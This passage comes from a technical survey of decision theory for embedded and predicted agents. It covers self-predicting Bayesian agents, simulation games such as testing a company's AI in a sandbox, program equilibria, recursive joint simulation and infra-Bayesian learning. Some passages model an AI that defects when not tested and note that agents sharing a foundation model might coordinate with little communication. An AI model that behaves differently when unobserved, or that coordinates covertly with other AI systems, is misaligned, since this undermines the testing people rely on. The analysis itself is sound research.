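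This differs from a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal coordinates the players' actions. A player who considers ignoring the signal still assumes that the others will follow their own signals, so cooperation remains impossible in a single prisoner's dilemma.

The main convergence theorem applies to infinitely repeated games in which players know their own payoffs and see each other's actions. It has three conditions:

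- Each player's mixture gives positive weight to the true universe.
- Each mixture satisfies the grain of uncertainty condition.
- Each player follows an embedded best response to its mixture.

For any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is then a time after which, with probability greater than $1-\varepsilon$, the players' continuing play is a subjective embedded equilibrium to within $\varepsilon$. If all players start with the same mixture, their play also comes close to an approximate embedded equilibrium.

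The theorem does not guarantee cooperation, since agents with a small $\alpha$ satisfy its conditions and defect forever. Self-prediction isn't sufficient for cooperation either. If the agents updated their beliefs only on percepts, as causal decision theory requires, defecting would always look better by 1. Cooperation therefore depends on accepting evidential reasoning, and earlier objections to that reasoning, such as XOR blackmail, can apply here.

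Meulemans and colleagues argue that causal reasoning is right for an agent outside the system it models, but they think it ignores useful evidence when the agent is inside that system. They also present their approach as an alternative to functional decision theory, which requires working out what would have happened if the agent's deterministic program had returned a different output. Nobody has given this counterfactual a satisfactory mathematical definition. Their agent doesn't need one, because it is uncertain which program it is running.

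### The Reflective Universal Inductor

The convergence theorem assumes that the mixture includes the true universe, with the agent in it. Meulemans and colleagues show how to construct such a mixture with a reflective oracle, and propose an alternative called the Reflective Universal Inductor.

A reflective oracle answers questions about any program's output, while the new oracle answers questions only about the agent's own mixture. It is asked whether, given a history $h$, the probability that the next bit is $b$ is greater than $p$. The mixture contains programs that may call this oracle. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random, which prevents the contradictions described in the previous section. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists, but don't know whether there is only one for a given prior.

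| | Reflective oracle | Reflective Universal Inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that never produce an output | The oracle divides their missing probability arbitrarily between 0 and 1 | They add nothing to the prediction |
| Calls to the oracle | Unlimited | Each program must fix a limit before it produces each bit |
| Priors | Agents may have different ones | All agents must have the same one |
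| Planning | Can cover an infinite future | Covers a finite number of steps, approximately |

Because of the limit on calls, an agent with the new oracle can't compute an exact best response over an infinite future. But it can plan further ahead and more accurately over time, and Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents that do this converge to approximate subjective equilibria. An agent that always plans the same number of steps ahead may fail to converge, for the same reason as Self-AIXI.

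The new oracle is closer to Solomonoff induction, because programs that produce no output don't affect its predictions. It also resembles a trained prediction model, which gives an answer directly instead of simulating agents that simulate each other. But all the agents still have to use the same oracle, whose answers are already consistent before play begins.

### Beliefs about actions never taken

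The convergence theorem for repeated games assumes that players know their payoffs. In general reinforcement learning, an agent has to learn its rewards and may not see what others do. Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents still converge to a form of subjective equilibrium that allows their private histories to be correlated. They also prove that in any environment, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs, so reaching such an equilibrium guarantees nothing about reward.

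Suppose two agents play Newcomb's problem repeatedly. One always one-boxes, believes that the opaque box would be empty if it ever two-boxed, and earns 10 a round. The other always two-boxes, believes that the opaque box is empty whatever it does, and earns 5 a round. Nothing contradicts either agent's belief.

An embedded agent may be especially prone to such traps. It can believe that departing from its usual policy is itself evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards. It then never departs from that policy, so it never finds out whether that belief is true.

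The usual remedy is to explore, for example by Thompson sampling, but Meulemans and colleagues leave its use by embedded agents to future work. They warn that random exploration can be unsafe, because an agent may try something that permanently disables it.

Exploration causes a different problem if a predictor reads the agent's policy. Like the ε-greedy learner described earlier, an agent that usually one-boxes nearly always finds a full box when it two-boxes at random. Unless it distinguishes random choices from deliberate ones, it learns that two-boxing is no sign of an empty box and starts to two-box. The exploring version of Self-AIXI is near-optimal, but that doesn't prevent the problem, because near-optimality is judged with the predictions held fixed, and two-boxing is then the better choice.

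In this general setting, agents with separate beliefs about themselves and their environment can also learn to cooperate with a twin. Meulemans and colleagues give such an agent the hypothesis that its environment copies its action. If the prior weight of that hypothesis is above the same threshold as before, two such agents end up cooperating, each falsely believing that its own choice causes the other's. Meulemans and colleagues consider the hypothesis ad hoc, whereas a simplicity prior gives a reason to expect identical agents. Both kinds of agent behave the same way here, so the embedded agent's advantage is a better reason to cooperate.

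### Agents built on foundation models

Meulemans and colleagues regard their theory as an idealised account of agents built on foundation models, which are large networks trained to predict text and other sequences. Such a network can predict both the agent's observations and its own next action, as the mixture $\rho$ does. Many deployed agents also share an underlying model, which is a clear source of functional similarity. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that agents that recognise this similarity might coordinate with very little communication.

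The ideal agent learns by exact Bayesian updating over a single unbroken history, whereas a foundation model learns by small adjustments to its parameters on large batches of separate examples, and then adapts to whatever is in its current context. It is an open problem whether this kind of training can produce reliable forecasts when other agents are also learning. The convergence theorems also don't cover agents that choose actions by reasoning in words, as many language models do.

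In the theory, an agent gains no new information by working out what another agent expects it to do and what it should therefore expect of the other. It only uses more computation to improve an imperfect prediction. An ideal agent would gain nothing from this, because its predictions already account for all levels of mutual prediction.

No real system can be that ideal agent, because the agent and some of the universes it has to consider are uncomputable. Meulemans and colleagues expect any practical approximation to lack a grain of truth, so the convergence theorems would not strictly apply to it. They leave open whether the benefits of self-prediction would then decline gradually or disappear.

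## What changes when the simulator is another player?

In the problems so far, the environment responded to the agent's policy by a fixed rule. Newcomb's predictor, for example, always forecasts the agent's choice and fills the box accordingly. But a person or company that can run a copy of an AI agent has aims of its own. It may decide that running the copy costs too much, and the agent may take advantage of that.

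*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) models this situation with simulation games. A simulation game starts with any game in which two players choose their actions at the same time, and gives one of them, the simulator, an extra option. The simulator can give up $c$ of its payoff to learn which action the other player is about to take and choose the best response to it. The other player can't tell whether the simulator has used this option.

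### A trust game

In their main example, Alice can let a company's AI manage her savings of $100,000. If she trusts the AI and it cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000. If it defects, she loses $100,000 and the company gains $150,000. If she walks out, both get nothing. Without simulation, the company does better by having the AI defect whenever Alice trusts it, so in equilibrium she walks out.

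Now suppose Alice can pay 7 to test the AI in a sandbox. She can't simply test it every time. The company would then always cooperate, Alice would save the 7 by trusting it blindly, and the company would go back to defecting. In the new equilibrium both sides randomise, each with odds that leave the other indifferent:

- The AI defects with probability $d$. A test saves Alice 100 whenever the AI would have defected, so it is worth $100d$ to her. This equals the cost of 7 when $d = 0.07$.
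- Alice trusts blindly with probability $t$ and otherwise tests. The company earns 25 by cooperating and $150t$ on average by defecting. These are equal when $t = 1/6$.

| Cost of a test | How often the AI defects | How often Alice tests | Alice's average gain | Company's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 5/6 | 0 | 25 |
| 7 | 7% | 5/6 | 16.25 | 25 |
| 2 | 2% | 5/6 | 22.5 | 25 |
| Just above 0 | almost never | 5/6 | almost 25 | 25 |

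As tests get cheaper, the company defects less, but Alice doesn't test more often. Her probability of testing has to keep the company indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and the company's payoffs don't depend on what she pays. If a test costs more than 20, Alice walks out, and if someone pays her to test, she always does. The old equilibrium also remains at any positive cost, because Alice walks out without testing if the company defects often enough.

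Newcomb's problem becomes a similar game if the host has something to lose. Suppose the opaque box contains 10 or nothing and the transparent one contains 5. The host gains 5 if it fills the opaque box and the agent one-boxes, loses 20 if it fills the box and the agent two-boxes, and gets nothing if it leaves the box empty. Without simulation, the agent two-boxes, so the host leaves the box empty and the agent gets 5.

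If the host can pay 1 to learn the agent's choice, there is also an equilibrium in which the agent two-boxes only 5 per cent of the time. The host pays to look in half the rounds and fills the box without looking in the other half. When the agent two-boxes, it gains 5 from the transparent box but loses the 10 half the time, so either choice earns it 10 on average. The host earns 3.75 on average.

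### When simulation helps and when it harms

Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation helps both players if lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation. More precisely, suppose that if the simulated player could commit to an action, both players would do better than in any equilibrium of the original game. Then, except in some games with ties, simulation adds an equilibrium that is better for both, as long as simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount.

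In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation can't help the simulated player. In other games it can harm the simulator, even when it is free and voluntary. In this example, the simulator chooses a row, the other player chooses a column, and the simulator's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is always better for the second player, so without simulation the second player chooses left and gets 1, while the simulator chooses down and gets 2. If the simulator is going to simulate the second player, however, the second player can choose right, expecting the simulator to reply with up. The second player then gets 2 and the simulator gets 1. This outcome is an additional equilibrium when simulation is free, and the original equilibrium disappears when simulation is subsidised.

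Simulation can also harm both players. Suppose you and a partner could each earn 100 from a joint business, but you have to protect your share with a four-letter password. If your partner can simulate your choice of password with little computation, he will steal your share. You foresee this and refuse to start the business, so neither of you earns the 100.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that determining whether simulation will help is computationally intractable for games in general, although it is easy when simulation is cheap and the game's payoffs have no special structure. In some games, both players gain only if simulation is neither free nor prohibitively expensive.

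### Agents with unpredictable coins

In these games, the simulator learns the other player's actual action, even if that player chooses at random. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies a simulator that learns only the probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who can predict a robot's random numbers wins every round, but knowing only that the robot plays each move a third of the time gives no advantage.

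This makes simulation useless in the trust game. Alice gains on average from trusting any AI that cooperates more than 80 per cent of the time, so the company has no reason to supply one that always cooperates. If she trusts an AI that cooperates exactly 80 per cent of the time, the company earns 50 on average instead of 25. Once Alice has paid for the test, she may as well trust this AI, because walking out won't get her money back. But she only breaks even on average by trusting it, so she can't recover the cost of the test. She therefore doesn't test, and walks out as before.

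The same thing happens with Newcomb's host. Let $p$ be the agent's probability of one-boxing. A host that learns only $p$ fills the box if $5p - 20(1-p)$ is at least zero, which means $p \ge 0.8$. If the host always looked, the agent would do best with $p = 0.8$ and earn 11. But the host would then only break even before paying to look, so it doesn't look, and the agent earns 5.

Bell and colleagues' predictor also uses only the probabilities, but it fills the box more often as $p$ increases. The best-responding host gives the agent no reason to raise $p$ above 0.8.

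Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can trust the AI partially. In the 2024 paper's example, each side gains 20 under full trust and 10 under partial trust if the AI cooperates. If it defects, Alice loses 100 under full trust and 25 under partial trust. She prefers full trust only if the AI cooperates at least 75/85 of the time, or about 88 per cent. An AI at that threshold still gives her an average gain of about 5.9, so testing can be worthwhile if it reduces her payoff by 2. In one equilibrium with these payoffs, the company supplies this AI 92 per cent of the time and one that always defects 8 per cent of the time. Alice sometimes tests the AI and sometimes trusts it partially without testing. She gains about 3.4 on average and the company about 17.2.

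Randomness that the simulator can't predict can also protect cooperation. A partner who learns only that you choose your password at random can't steal your money, so the joint business can go ahead. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in some games where privacy matters, both players do better if the simulator learns only the probabilities of the other player's actions.

### Programs that simulate each other

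So far only one player could simulate the other. In a program game, each player submits a program, each program receives the other's source code, and the programs choose the actions. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

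The earliest solution is a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, neither can gain by switching to a different program. But a single extra space in one of the programs makes both defect.

A more natural idea is to run the opponent's program and copy its action. If both programs do this, however, each runs the other forever. A reflective oracle would end the regress, but any probability of cooperation would be consistent as long as it was the same for both. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, ends it by adding one line at the start:

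1. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, cooperate without looking.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against this one and copy its action.

When two such programs meet, each level of simulation has probability $\varepsilon$ of being the last. The expected number of nested simulations is $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$, which is 9 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 99 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The deepest simulation cooperates, and every level above copies that move, so both programs always cooperate.

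To see when this is an equilibrium, suppose the opponent submits a program that cooperates with probability $p$. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability $\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)p$. Defecting is worth 1 more to the opponent whatever the other program does, and the other program's cooperation is worth 3, so the opponent's payoff is

$$3\big(\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)p\big) + (1-p).$$

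This rises with $p$ if $3(1-\varepsilon) > 1$, so full cooperation is a best response when $\varepsilon \le 2/3$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a program that always defects earns 1.3, compared with 3 for one that always cooperates.

The solution also works with quite different programs, such as those that cooperate if they can prove that their own cooperation implies the opponent's. This is easy to prove about an opponent that either cooperates outright or copies them, so both cooperate.

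In *49*, a podcast interview with Oesterheld, Filan (2026) objected that a program with a small $\varepsilon$ wastes time going back and forth. Oesterheld replied that a compiler could recognise the pattern and pick the depth at random without running every level. Filan also found it sad that the program cooperates with an opponent that would cooperate no matter what, and so misses an easy gain. Oesterheld thought exploiting such an opponent could be risky, because another program might check how you treat unconditional cooperators before deciding whether to cooperate with you.

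The method breaks down with three players. A program that simulates both opponents starts $2 - 2\varepsilon$ new simulations on average, so if $\varepsilon$ is below one half, simulations multiply faster than they stop. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all programs the same list of random numbers. A program stops simulating if the first number is below $\varepsilon$. Otherwise it passes the rest of the list to every program it simulates, so every chain of simulations stops at the same depth.

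With a shared list, programs of this kind can sustain almost any outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Cooper and colleagues show that without a shared list, programs that rely on simulation can't sustain every equilibrium that exact-copy programs can.

### One simulation for both players

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), both players watch the same simulation. Before they act, a device tries to simulate their whole situation, including the device itself. It succeeds with probability $p$. If it fails, the players at that level must act immediately. Players see everything that happened in the simulations nested below them, but don't know whether they are being simulated themselves. Only the real players' actions affect the payoffs.

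This game is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game with discount factor $p$, meaning that the same strategies earn the same average payoffs in both. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and reality to the last. The probability of exactly $k$ levels, counting reality, is $p^{k-1}(1-p)$, which is also the weight of round $k$ in the repeated game once the weights are scaled to sum to 1.

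Suppose both players cooperate unless they have seen a defection in a level below. For a player about to act, defecting raises the payoff by 1 if the player is in the real world, which has probability $1-p$. If the player is in a simulation, the real players will see the defection and both defect, which lowers the payoff by 2. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting if $2p \ge 1-p$, or $p \ge 1/3$.

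Thirding and one version of halfing both give these probabilities, because each level has a different number of levels below it, so no two decisions in the same game look alike. Another version of halfing gives different probabilities, because it favours possibilities in which the player makes fewer decisions, even if no two of those decisions look alike. A simulated player's action causes what the real players see, so cooperation here doesn't depend on evidential reasoning, unlike the cooperation between twins in the previous section.

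Cooperation requires the recursion to be open-ended. If the device could run at most three simulations, players who saw three would know they were real and would defect. Players who saw two would then have no reason to cooperate either, and so on down to the deepest level. Even with open-ended recursion, mutual defection is an equilibrium, and so are some unfair arrangements. For example, one player could demand to defect against a cooperating partner whenever the number of levels below is divisible by 10, and threaten to stop cooperating if the partner refuses.

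### What a learning agent would do

These results describe players who already know the game, but an agent that learns from rewards may miss the cooperative outcome. Suppose a value learner repeatedly faces Oesterheld's program, which runs the learner's current policy with fresh random numbers. The opponent's response depends only on the policy, so this is a Newcomblike decision process. Defecting is worth 1 more than cooperating under every policy, so a learner that meets the conditions of Bell and colleagues' theorem can converge only to defection. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it then earns 1.3. A learner that also measures the opponent's response finds that its payoff rises by 1.7 per unit of $p$, so it learns to cooperate.

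A best-responding simulator is harder to learn about. If Newcomb's host always looks at the probabilities, the agent's reward falls as $p$ rises, except for a jump at $p = 0.8$. An agent that starts at $p = 1$ and follows the local slope earns more until it reaches 0.8, where it gets 11. After the next small step, the host leaves the box empty and the reward drops to about 1. The slope still favours two-boxing, so the agent continues to $p = 0$ and earns 5. To detect the jump, the agent has to compare policies on both sides of 0.8.

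In recursive joint simulation, a learner rewarded only for real actions also learns that defecting earns a reward 1 higher than cooperating after any history. Its designers could instead train it in the equivalent repeated game, where every round gives a reward. There it could learn that defecting now lowers its rewards in later rounds, although it might still settle on mutual defection.

Agents can also learn which program to submit. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) reports experiments in which language models wrote programs for such games, including programs that parse the opponent's code and adapt to it. A learner that chooses whole programs can compare their total payoffs, which reflect how the opponent responds to each program.

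### Simulators that don't best-respond

A simulator that always best-responds can't carry out a threat that would hurt itself, so Alice has to accept an AI that cooperates 80 per cent of the time. If she could commit to testing every time and rejecting any AI that might defect, the company would earn 25 if it supplied an AI that always cooperates and nothing if it didn't. In the prisoner's dilemma, a best-responding simulator would defect whatever it learned. Oesterheld's program gets cooperation only because it copies the opponent instead of best-responding.

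Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that the best-response assumption limits their results. They also assume that simulation is perfectly accurate and that the simulator will later deal with the same agent it simulated. A company could violate the second assumption by sharing fake code or by changing the code after sharing it.

A further assumption is that the agent can't distinguish a simulation from reality. Kovarik and colleagues think this is possible in simple settings. In their example, Alice and Bob each give a trusted third party a program that decides how much to donate to a charity, based on what both programs did in simulations. The programs receive only lists of numbers, so they can't tell which run determines the real donation. If the programs had to send the money from their owners' online bank accounts, the third party would need convincing replicas of the banks' systems.

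## Can an agent act well when none of its models fits the predictor?

Players in simulation games know in advance how the other player can respond to them, but an agent that has to learn how its predictor works may find that every model it can hold is wrong. Diffractor (Alexander Appel) and Vanessa Kosoy argue in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) that this is normal for an agent in the real world.

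A learning agent can use only hypotheses that it has the computing power to evaluate. If its environment needs more computing power than the agent has, none of these hypotheses describes the environment exactly. This happens when the environment contains a predictor that runs the agent's program, because the environment must then compute everything the agent does as well as the rest of the world. The agent's prior therefore has no grain of truth, meaning that it gives the true environment zero probability. A reflective oracle would solve this problem, but no real machine has one.

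Bayesian learning can go badly wrong when none of the agent's models fits the predictor. In Newcomb's problem, suppose an agent one-boxes half the time and the predictor reads its policy, so the opaque box is full in half the rounds. The agent considers only two hypotheses, that the box is full 90 per cent of the time or 20 per cent of the time, and starts by giving them equal probability. After 100 rounds with 50 full boxes, Bayes' rule gives odds of about three trillion to one in favour of 20 per cent. The agent becomes almost certain of a wrong figure because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other.

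Both hypotheses also leave out the effect of the policy, so the agent concludes that it should two-box. Once it always two-boxes, the box is always empty. This fits the 20 per cent hypothesis better than the 90 per cent one, so the agent doesn't discover its mistake.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

Infra-Bayesianism, Diffractor and Vanessa's framework, uses hypotheses that describe only part of the world. One of their examples is "every other bit is a 0", which leaves the remaining bits unspecified. Mathematically, the hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions with that property. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which of them is correct, meaning it doesn't assign probabilities to them.

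The agent picks the policy whose lowest expected reward over the set is highest. If the hypothesis is true, the agent's expected reward is at least that much, however complicated the rest of the world is. Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* applies this to large decision problems. An agent can merge many states into a few, treat the details it ignores as Knightian uncertainty, and still have a performance guarantee for the full problem.

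Updating such a set is harder than updating a single distribution. Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate the difficulty with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails". It has Knightian uncertainty between two environments:

- **Copy** pays 1 if the agent names the side the coin shows, and 0 otherwise.
- **Reverse heads** pays 0.5 after tails, whatever the agent says. After heads, it pays 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads".

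| Policy | Value in Copy | Value in Reverse heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Name the side the coin shows | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Always saying "tails" is the best of the four deterministic policies. But if the coin lands heads and the agent considers only what can still happen, "heads" and "tails" each give a reward of 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. The worst case is 0 for both, so the agent no longer has a reason to say "tails" as planned.

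To keep to the plan, the agent has to remember the reward it would have received in each environment after tails. Saying "tails" after tails adds 0.5 to its expected reward in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse heads. With these amounts included, the worst-case expected reward is 0.5 for saying "tails" after heads and 0.25 for saying "heads", as in the table.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is therefore a set of pairs $(\lambda\mu, b)$, where $\mu$ is a probability distribution over histories, $\lambda$ is a weight and $b$ is an offset. If $f(h)$ is the total reward in history $h$, a pair has the value

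$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b,$$

and the hypothesis has the value of its lowest pair. When the agent makes an observation, it removes the histories that the observation rules out and adds their expected reward to $b$. In the example, both environments start with $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 0$. After heads, both have $\lambda = 0.5$, while $b$ is 0.5 for Copy and 0.25 for Reverse heads. The agent then rescales all the values together, which doesn't change their order. If the set contains only one distribution, this procedure gives the same result as Bayes' rule.

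### The Nirvana trick

The environments in these sets respond only to actions, not to policies. But the agent evaluates each policy in its worst-case environment, which can differ from one policy to another. The Nirvana trick uses this to represent a predictor.

For Newcomb's problem, the set contains one environment in which the predictor has forecast one-boxing and filled the opaque box, and another in which it has forecast two-boxing and left the box empty. If the agent's action contradicts the forecast, the agent gets an unlimited reward, which Diffractor and Vanessa call Nirvana. With 10 or nothing in the opaque box and 5 in the transparent one, the payoffs are:

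| Policy | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | 10 | unlimited | 10 |
| Two-box | unlimited | 5 | 5 |

The agent one-boxes. Without the unlimited rewards, the worst case for one-boxing would be an empty box, worth 0, so the agent would two-box for a guaranteed 5.

The unlimited reward only prevents a wrong forecast from being the worst case, and the agent never collects it. We could get the same answer by deleting the two cells where the forecast is wrong. The trick is therefore not an independent argument for one-boxing, since whoever writes down the hypothesis has already assumed that the predictor is right. The trick is useful because it lets the agent handle a predictor with the same sets, worst cases and updates that it uses for everything else.

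The trick doesn't work for randomised policies. An agent that one-boxes with probability one half has some chance of contradicting either forecast, so its expected reward would be infinite in both environments. Diffractor and Vanessa therefore allow only deterministic policies. An agent that wants to randomise, as in Death in Damascus, has to choose to use a random number generator in the environment. The agent can then consider that the generator may be biased or that a predictor may be able to read it.

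*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, the last part of Gelb's sequence, replaces the unlimited reward with missing probability. The agent minimises a loss between 0 and 1. If its action contradicts the forecast, the model assigns no probability to anything that follows, so later events add nothing to the expected loss and the contradiction counts as the best possible outcome. If a reward of 15 is a loss of 0 and a reward of 0 is a loss of 1, the worst-case loss is 1/3 for one-boxing and 2/3 for two-boxing.

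The same construction gives the best policy in two other problems from earlier sections. The agent refuses to pay in the termite dilemma, and it pays Omega in Nesov's puzzle. Evidential decision theory recommends the best policy only in Newcomb's problem, and causal decision theory only in the termite dilemma.

### Forecasts that the agent can't disprove

The trick works only if the agent has some chance of contradicting a wrong forecast. That condition fails in the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where the predictor fills the first box only if it forecasts that the agent would one-box on seeing it full. An agent that would do so earns 10 if the forecast is right. But the set also contains an environment in which the predictor has forecast two-boxing and left the first box empty. The agent never sees a full box there, so it can't contradict the forecast, and the most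 it can get is the 5 in the other box.

An agent that would one-box on seeing a full box and two-box on seeing an empty one therefore has a worst case of 5, and so does an agent that always two-boxes. The theory gives no reason to prefer one policy to the other, although the first policy earns twice as much against a predictor that is always right.

The difficulty doesn't arise if the predictor leaves the first box empty only when it forecasts that the agent would two-box on seeing it empty. If that forecast is wrong, the agent sees the empty box and one-boxes, which contradicts the forecast. Under this rule, the agent finds the best policy, which is to one-box on seeing an empty box and two-box on seeing a full one. With that policy, the box is always full and the agent earns 15.

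Gelb distinguishes these cases with a condition called pseudocausality, which requires an optimal policy such that every worse policy has some chance of reaching a situation where the two act differently. The problem with the full box fails this condition because always two-boxing differs from the best policy only when the box is full, and an agent that always two-boxes never finds it full. Gelb proves that when the condition holds, an agent that plays repeatedly and follows the best policy for the infra-Bayesian model also does as well as possible in the real problem, in the limit where it gives future rounds full weight.

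One remedy is to assume that the predictor sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose it fills the box 1 per cent of the time even when it forecasts that the agent would two-box on seeing it full. With unlimited rewards, any such chance is enough. With missing probability, the agent also needs many rounds:

- In a single round, the two policies still have the same worst case. A contradiction counts as a reward of 15, so an agent that would one-box on seeing a full box has a worst case of $0.99 \times 5 + 0.01 \times 15 = 5.1$. An agent that always two-boxes actually gets the 15 when the predictor fills the box by mistake, so its worst case is 5.1 too.
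- Over 100 rounds, a predictor that keeps making the wrong forecast has a 63 per cent chance of being contradicted at least once, and one contradiction cancels the loss of the whole run. The worst case for the agent that would one-box is now a predictor that is right every time, which is worth 10 a round. Always two-boxing is still worth 5.1.

Another proposal is to manually add to the model an infinitesimal chance of contradicting the forecast. This works even for a perfect predictor, provided the reward for a contradiction is unlimited.

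### The first implementation

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues published the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles problems with a single state and finitely many outcomes. The agent stores only the corner points of each set, because the lowest value always occurs at a corner and updating creates no new corners.

Their agent doesn't use the Nirvana trick in Newcomb's problem. Its beliefs depend directly on its policy. It goes through a list of candidate policies, some of them randomised, calculates what each would earn given the predictor's response, and follows the best. One-boxing pays 10 or 0 and two-boxing pays 11 or 1. With the unreliable predictor described earlier, which has accuracy $\alpha$, raising the probability of one-boxing changes the average reward at the rate

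$$10(2\alpha - 1) - 1 = 20\alpha - 11,$$

which is positive if $\alpha$ is above 0.55. At 0.9, always one-boxing earns 9 and always two-boxing earns 2. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent switched to one-boxing at the predicted accuracy.

In this experiment, Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy, and it made no updates. Because it had no uncertainty about the problem, planning for the worst case was the same as maximising expected reward. The experiment shows that the agent can plan against a predictor whose accuracy it has been given, but it doesn't test an agent whose models all fail to fit the predictor.

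Aryal and colleagues tested learning in a different problem, the trap bandit, which has no predictor. The agent repeatedly chooses between two arms. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. A safe world has no other outcomes, but in a risky world the arm that gives rewards more often is also a trap that occasionally loses the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm gives rewards more often, but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is safe or risky. The Bayesian agents in the table start with a probability that the world is risky and take the action with the highest expected reward.

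| Worlds | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Regret here is the expected reward lost compared with an agent that knows the world. The numbers fit runs of 100 rounds in which the trap goes off once in 100 pulls, so each pull of the trapped arm adds 9.6 to regret on average. In the median run, the infra-Bayesian agent pulled that arm once, learned that it was the arm with the higher reward, and avoided it afterward. The Bayesian agent with the wrong prior pulled it more than 60 times.

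In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent avoided the higher-reward arm for the same reason. It took the worse arm in 99 rounds out of 100 and lost 0.4 each time.

The Bayesian agent fails only if its prior is far from the truth. If $r$ is the probability that the world is risky, a Bayesian that knows which arm pays more often expects $0.7 - 10r$ from that arm and 0.3 from the other. It therefore avoids the trap whenever $r$ is above 4 per cent. The Bayesian that did badly started with $r$ at 1 per cent when the true probability was 99 per cent. When 1 per cent was correct, its average regret over all runs, including the rare risky ones, was about 6 or 7 by the same arithmetic, compared with 39 for the infra-Bayesian agent.

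### Is worst-case planning too cautious?

The worst thing that could happen to an agent in the next second is probably that something destroys it, and this is no guide to what it should do. Defenders of infra-Bayesianism reply that the agent takes the worst case only within each hypothesis. It can still give the hypotheses ordinary weights $w_i$ and score a policy $\pi$ by

$$\sum_i w_i \min_{e \in H_i} V_e(\pi),$$

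where $V_e(\pi)$ is the value of the policy in environment $e$ and $H_i$ is the set for hypothesis $i$. A hypothesis under which the agent is doomed whatever it does adds the same amount to every policy's score, so it has no effect on the choice. Other hypotheses can set a limit on how likely a disaster is.

In Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent gives weight $w$ to the hypothesis with the Nirvana trick and the remaining weight to the hypothesis that the contents of the opaque box are unknown and unrelated to its policy. Under the second hypothesis, the worst case is an empty box, so one-boxing is worth 0 and two-boxing is worth 5. Overall, one-boxing scores $10w$ and two-boxing scores 5, so the agent one-boxes if $w$ is above one half.

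An agent with several hypotheses can also learn to be less cautious. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) measure regret by comparing a learner's total reward with what the best action guarantees under a given hypothesis. Several hypotheses can be true at once, since each describes only part of the world. A learner with low regret under all of them earns, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees.

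Another experiment by Aryal and colleagues illustrates the difference. One arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities can change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an expected payoff of at least 0.4 per round. It does so even if the first arm pays more often for a long time, because an adversary might make the first arm pay less once the agent switches to it. But this agent has only one hypothesis. A low-regret learner that also considered the hypothesis that the first arm always pays with probability at least 0.6 would eventually average at least about 0.6 if that hypothesis were true.

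Learning of this kind takes time, and in the trap bandit it can lose the agent a lot of reward. In a risky world, an agent that pulls the higher-reward arm until the trap goes off loses 960 on average. In a safe world, it gains 0.4 a round by pulling that arm, so it needs 2,400 rounds to gain 960. In a run of 100 rounds, avoiding the arm is sensible unless the agent has good reason to think that risky worlds are rare. Infra-Bayesianism can't provide that reason if the agent has only Knightian uncertainty about how common risky worlds are.

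### What can such an agent learn?

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proved regret bounds for problems with a single state, where each action has a set of possible reward distributions instead of one. Appel and Kosoy extended this to a general theory of which classes of hypotheses an agent can learn with regret that grows no faster than the number of rounds raised to a fixed power less than one. Their method predicts by imitating a prediction market.

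For problems with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each, they prove a regret bound that grows roughly like

$$H\sqrt{S^3 A T}.$$

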